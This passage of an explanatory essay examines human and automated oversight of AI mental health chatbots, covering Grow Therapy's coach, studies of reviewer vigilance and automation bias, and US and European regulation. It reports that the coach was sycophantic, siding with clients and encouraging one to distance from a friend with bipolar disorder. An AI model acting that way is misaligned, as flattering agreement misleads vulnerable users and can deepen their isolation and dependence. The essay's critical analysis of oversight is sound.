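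A paused client can also open ChatGPT instead, where no therapist gets an alert. Scult and colleagues acknowledge this and write that, in their experience, clients appreciate the benefits of a supervised tool, but they don't report how many switched.

### What the clinicians found

The clinicians found two faults that led to changes. One was that the safety model sent people with symptoms of panic to crisis services unnecessarily. The team adjusted the model's thresholds, and Scult and colleagues report fewer false alarms with no loss in detecting real danger, but give no numbers for either.

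False alarms are hard to avoid when real emergencies are rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves serious danger, and a safety model detects 95% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 conversations it would raise 95 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so about 91% of alerts would be wrong. A therapist who gets ten needless alerts for every useful one may start to ignore them. Alerts that interrupt a conversation can also upset users. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) describes a participant who told ChatGPT about a traumatic childhood experience and had the message flagged under OpenAI's content policy, which made the exchange awkward.

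The other fault was sycophancy. The coach accepted clients' descriptions of people they were in conflict with and didn't help them consider their own part in the conflict. The team traced this partly to the coach's memory. As a conversation went on, the coach took in more of the client's version of events and increasingly mirrored their feelings. When the team gave it less of the earlier conversation, its scores for avoiding sycophancy improved. A shorter memory could cause other problems, however, such as losing a client's earlier mention of skipping their medication.

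One of the paper's examples shows what automated scoring can miss. In an invented conversation, a client complains about a friend with bipolar disorder, and the coach encourages the client to pull away from the friend. The scoring model rated the coach "Unacceptable" for sycophancy but "Good" for not encouraging dependence. A client who drops a friend on a coach's advice may well rely on the coach more afterwards, which a score for a single conversation can't capture.

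### How much the coaching data can show

Scult and colleagues report that conversations the scoring model had flagged as poor were about four times as likely as the others to look poor to human reviewers. Flagging therefore helps reviewers spend their time well. But it doesn't follow that they see most of the problems. If f is the share of conversations that the model flags, the share of all poor conversations that are among the flagged ones is:

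4f / (4f + 1 − f)

If the model flags 10% of conversations, it would catch about 31% of the poor ones (0.4 / 1.3) and miss the rest. If it flags 30%, it would catch about 63%. The paper doesn't report the share flagged or the number of poor conversations. It also doesn't report whether reviewers knew the model's score when they gave their own, which could have influenced them.

Two other figures suggest a benefit but don't establish one. Clients' language became more positive or hopeful by the end of 61.9% of conversations, and clients expressed more motivation or readiness to act in 64.9%. A language model made both judgements from the text, and nobody asked the clients. There was no comparison group, so people might have calmed down just as much by writing in a diary. A coach that agreed with everything might also produce hopeful language. All the clients had a therapist too, which makes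 it even harder to attribute any improvement to the coach.

Three of the paper's five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises the company, and the fifth is working with it on research. They deserve some credit for publishing two faults in their own product. Still, the paper is best read as a detailed description of how a company can organise oversight. It doesn't show that this kind of oversight makes clients safer than another kind would.

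### Whether reviewing every reply is safest

Scult and colleagues argue that having clinicians review every output fails at scale and may even reduce safety. They point to research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth simulated radar duty by having people watch a pointer for occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Reviewing a good AI system's outputs is a similar task, and it gets harder as the system improves because mistakes become rarer.

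Reviewers may also suffer from automation bias, a tendency to accept what a machine suggests without checking it properly. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested this with 27 radiologists, who assessed mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Even the most experienced radiologists did worse when the suggestion was wrong, choosing the right category for about 46% of the images, compared with about 82% when it was correct. Accuracy fell further among the least experienced, from about 80% to 20%.

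Both experiments differ somewhat from checking a chatbot's replies. A reviewer can reread a message, but Mackworth's participants couldn't look again at a pointer movement they had missed. A therapist may also find a client's conversation more absorbing than a clock face. The research makes it likely that reviewers would miss some bad replies, but we can't estimate how many from it.

A reviewer who misses some bad replies still stops the others. In the UK trial of personal advice, 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages contained potentially harmful advice, or 900 in a million. A tired reviewer who missed 30% of them would let 270 through, which is much better than 900. Reviewing every reply could reduce safety only through some further effect:

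- **The company relaxes.** It might drop its software checks because a person is now responsible.
- **The user relaxes.** As with a curated library, people may check a reply less carefully if they know that a professional approved it.
- **Help arrives late.** A person who writes at 2 a.m. may have to wait until a clinician wakes up.

Delay is probably the strongest objection to review by therapists, because they couldn't approve each reply while the client waited. Reading time is a weaker objection than Scult and colleagues imply, at least for their own service. If a conversation takes five minutes to read, all 352,649 conversations would take about 29,000 hours. More than half of the company's 25,000 clinicians had a client who used the coach, so each would spend less than two and a half hours reading over ten months. Therapists could read everything afterwards if somebody paid them to.

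It therefore makes sense to require advance approval only for the few suggestions that are risky and can wait, such as a change to a treatment plan. Even then, the clinician should ideally form an opinion before seeing the AI's. A service could measure how well reviewers do by adding known bad replies to the queue, without ever sending them to a client, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

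### Helpers who receive AI suggestions

AI can also advise the person who gives the support. The best-known test is a 2023 trial of HAILEY, a system that suggested more empathic wording. Sharma and colleagues recruited 300 volunteer peer supporters from TalkLife, an online support network, to reply to posts from people who were struggling. A randomly chosen half could ask HAILEY for feedback while they wrote. It might suggest adding a sentence that acknowledged the person's feelings, and the supporter could accept, reword or ignore the suggestion.

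Replies written with HAILEY's feedback scored 19.6% higher on empathy. Among volunteers who said they found it difficult to give support, the gain was 38.9%. The researchers concluded that the volunteers used the feedback without relying on it too much, and many felt more confident afterwards.

The conclusion about reliance is weaker than the one about empathy. The trial included no deliberately wrong suggestions from HAILEY, so it couldn't measure how often supporters would accept a bad one. For safety, the supporters also wrote their replies outside the live platform, so nobody in distress read them. The trial therefore couldn't show that more empathic replies help more, though they are probably more pleasant to receive. HAILEY also predates current language models, which can write the whole reply. Volunteers who only have to press "send" may not think about the person's problem as they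 must when editing a sentence.

Researchers have recently tried using AI to train helpers before they talk to anyone seeking support. Louie and colleagues (2025) had 94 novice counsellors practise with a simulated client. Those who also received AI feedback got better at asking questions and reflecting back what the client had said. The others did not improve at these skills, and their empathy declined. Training has an advantage over live suggestions because counsellors later talk to clients without AI, so they can't copy what it writes. But a whole class of trainees could learn the same mistake from bad feedback. The trial also tested counsellors' skills on simulated clients, who are more predictable than real ones.

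It is therefore still unclear how much helpers over-rely on AI advice. Researchers could answer much of this question by giving counsellors a mix of sound and flawed suggestions for invented clients, then scoring their responses to each kind separately, as in the quiz experiments described earlier. The radiologists' results suggest that experience would reduce overreliance but not prevent it.

### What users think of human safeguards

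Some users want a human safeguard too. Volpato and colleagues studied 24 adults who used general-purpose AI for emotional support at least weekly. Participants kept diaries for two weeks, then gave interviews. Eleven argued for closer links between AI and human support to protect vulnerable people. Some wouldn't recommend AI to anyone with severe depression, schizophrenia or thoughts of self-harm. One saw AI as a bridge in places with few psychologists.

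Seventeen of the same 24 people also liked AI because no human was involved who might judge them or pass on their secrets. If clients know that their therapist can read everything, some may leave out their worst thoughts or take them to a chatbot that nobody monitors. Oversight could then catch fewer crises than it appears to.

One participant suggested a compromise in which the AI summarises the conversation for a human helper, who makes the important decisions without knowing the user's identity. This would protect privacy and might encourage users to be honest. But the helper couldn't send an ambulance without knowing who the user was, and would depend on the AI to include the detail that mattered. Participants also tended to think that users are mainly responsible if they follow bad advice. The researchers caution that people may feel differently when they are the ones harmed.

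Most of the participants were young people in British cities, and the study excluded anyone taking medication for their mental health, so it provides little evidence about what people with severe illness want. Reddit users in Noshin and Sultana's study proposed more automatic measures, such as limits on use, clear notices and human intervention when someone mentions suicide. A limit on use might help a person who can't stop, but it could also cut someone off during a bad night.

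### Professional guidance and medical-device rules

The American Psychological Association (APA) issued ethical guidance on AI for psychologists in 2025. According to Scult and colleagues, it emphasises substantive oversight by clinicians. In a separate health advisory that year, the APA told the public not to use chatbots or wellness apps as a substitute for professional care. Such guidance shapes how psychologists use AI, but it doesn't bind the companies that make chatbots.

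Medical-device law usually applies only to products that companies intend for a medical purpose. In the United States, software that a company offers as a treatment for depression can count as a medical device, and the company may then need the FDA's authorisation to sell it. These rules usually do not apply to software offered only for general wellness. When an FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI for mental health in November 2025, the agency had not authorised any generative AI device for that use.

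The UK regulator takes a similar approach. Its 2025 guidance on digital mental health technology bases a product's status on its intended purpose and what the software does. A company can therefore face lighter rules by claiming less for its product, even if people use it in the same way. A student with depression who asks ChatGPT for help gets none of the protection these rules give users of an approved device.

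The European Union's AI Act adds rules that don't depend on a medical claim. It bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social situation in ways that cause significant harm. Ordinary bad advice probably wouldn't meet that standard. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, and requires companies to make overseers aware of automation bias. These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Awareness also offers only modest protection, since people can know about automation bias and still be prone to it.

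### State laws in the US

American states have moved faster than the federal government. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 bills on chatbots in state legislatures this year. The laws broadly either restrict AI therapy or regulate companion chatbots, which build an ongoing relationship with the user.

| State | Main rules | Status in late 2026 |
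| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois | Bans AI therapy, and requires professionals to approve AI's recommendations | In force since August 2025 |
| Nevada | Bans companies from presenting AI as able to provide mental health care | In force since July 2025 |
| Utah | Requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and restricts the sale of users' data | In force since May 2025 |
| California | Requires companion chatbots to have safeguards, including a plan for users with suicidal thoughts | In force since January 2026, with a stricter law on children signed in September |
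| New York | Requires companion chatbots to refer users with suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and to remind users that they are not human | In force since November 2025, with wider limits for children enacted in October 2026 |

Counting the state bans on AI therapy chatbots is difficult because published lists differ. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. An app company's list, *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), has six states with laws on AI therapy or mental health chatbots. It leaves out Colorado and Maine but includes Utah, which regulates these chatbots without banning them. Moen counted only laws available to read on official sites, which may explain some of the difference.

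Illinois has one of the strictest laws. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they may use AI only for supporting tasks such as scheduling, billing and keeping records. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or mental states, or communicate with clients therapeutically. They must review and approve any treatment recommendations it produces. Each violation can cost up to $10,000. The state's regulator, IDFPR (2025), reports that the law passed unanimously and quotes the Illinois branch of the National Association of Social Workers in support.

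The Act defines therapeutic communication broadly, to include emotional support, reassurance and guidance on coping in a clinical or professional setting. An AI coach like Grow Therapy's might therefore break the law in Illinois, unless the state accepted that coaching isn't therapy. The ban on detecting mental states could also cover a safety model that looks for suicidal thoughts. If so, Illinois would be prohibiting one of the more useful forms of oversight while requiring clinicians to approve recommendations one by one, which they may do badly. A court or the regulator might read the text more narrowly.

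The Act exempts self-help materials that are available to the public and aren't presented as therapy. A library of recovery stories like NEON would probably qualify. Peer support is exempt too, but only from people with experience of mental illness or addiction, so a chatbot playing the part of a peer presumably wouldn't be exempt. ChatGPT, the chatbot most people use, is harder to classify. OpenAI doesn't sell it as therapy, and a conversation at home doesn't seem to be a clinical setting, so the law probably doesn't cover it.

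California's Senate Bill 903 would have prohibited AI from providing or advertising therapy and set standards for how professionals use it, according to its sponsor, Senator Steve Padilla. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 903* (2026), cited concern about overreliance on "AI therapists" with no clinical oversight. The bill passed the Senate by 40 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 74 to 1, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903*.

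On the same day, the governor signed a law to protect the judgement of doctors and other licensed providers who use AI tools in patient care (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). Such a law could help a clinician who disagrees with the software and fears trouble from an employer, but it can't help one who doesn't notice that the software is wrong.

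California has gone further on companion chatbots. A law signed on 10 September requires operators to undergo independent child-safety audits and lets a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent, sue over violations (summarised in WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). Independent auditors have less reason than a company's own staff to overlook faults. They will find more if they can read real conversations and follow the same child over time, because checking single replies would miss growing dependence.

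*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) identifies 12 states with companion chatbot laws. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The laws commonly require chatbots to disclose that they are AI, protect minors and have a plan for crises, and they forbid chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. New York has since added broader restrictions (Associated Press, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026).

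Neither a crisis plan nor a reminder that the chatbot isn't human does much to reduce overreliance, though the plan addresses the most urgent danger and the reminder is easy to add. Most people in the UK trial said they followed the chatbot's advice despite a warning to be cautious. The rules for crises also don't help an isolated adult who has stopped seeing anyone but is never suicidal.

### People who have no other help

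The main objection to these bans is that they could take help away from people who have no alternative. According to Padilla's own press release for the California bill, nearly a third of the state's residents live in areas with too few mental health providers. Someone there who loses access to an app may not find a therapist instead. After Illinois passed its law, Slingshot AI blocked its chatbot Ash in the state. In the Mexican trial of Mindsurf, women with the app felt better and were also more likely to see a professional, so a ban on similar apps might reduce the use of therapy that it is meant to protect.

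Supporters of the bans can reply that a shortage of therapists doesn't make a chatbot safe. A person with no therapist and few friends has nobody to notice when the advice is bad, so a faulty chatbot could do the most harm to the people who most need a substitute for therapy. If the shortage were reason enough to allow chatbots, companies could use it to justify selling almost anything. A ban may also keep up the pressure on states to pay for more therapists, although the Illinois law doesn't fund any.

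In trials, adults with mild to moderate distress benefited modestly from purpose-built apps that had some monitoring, and a ban would deprive them of that benefit. The trials provide no such evidence for using chatbots with people in psychosis or mania, and most excluded people at high risk. The case for requiring a clinician is much stronger for these groups.

The bans also restrict the wrong products first. If a ban removes an app with a safety monitor, its users can still open a general-purpose chatbot, which may have weaker safeguards and whose conversations no therapist sees. Whether a ban protects anyone depends largely on whether these users switch to a chatbot, find a therapist or go without, and that is unclear.

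Utah's law rewards oversight without banning mental health chatbots. It gives companies a legal defence if they involve licensed therapists in developing the chatbot, test and monitor it, and file their safety policy with the state. A company can still write an excellent policy and follow it poorly, so the state would need to check what happens in real conversations. Even if well enforced, the law would not cover general-purpose chatbots unless lawmakers extended it to any product that large numbers of people use for support, whatever its maker calls it.
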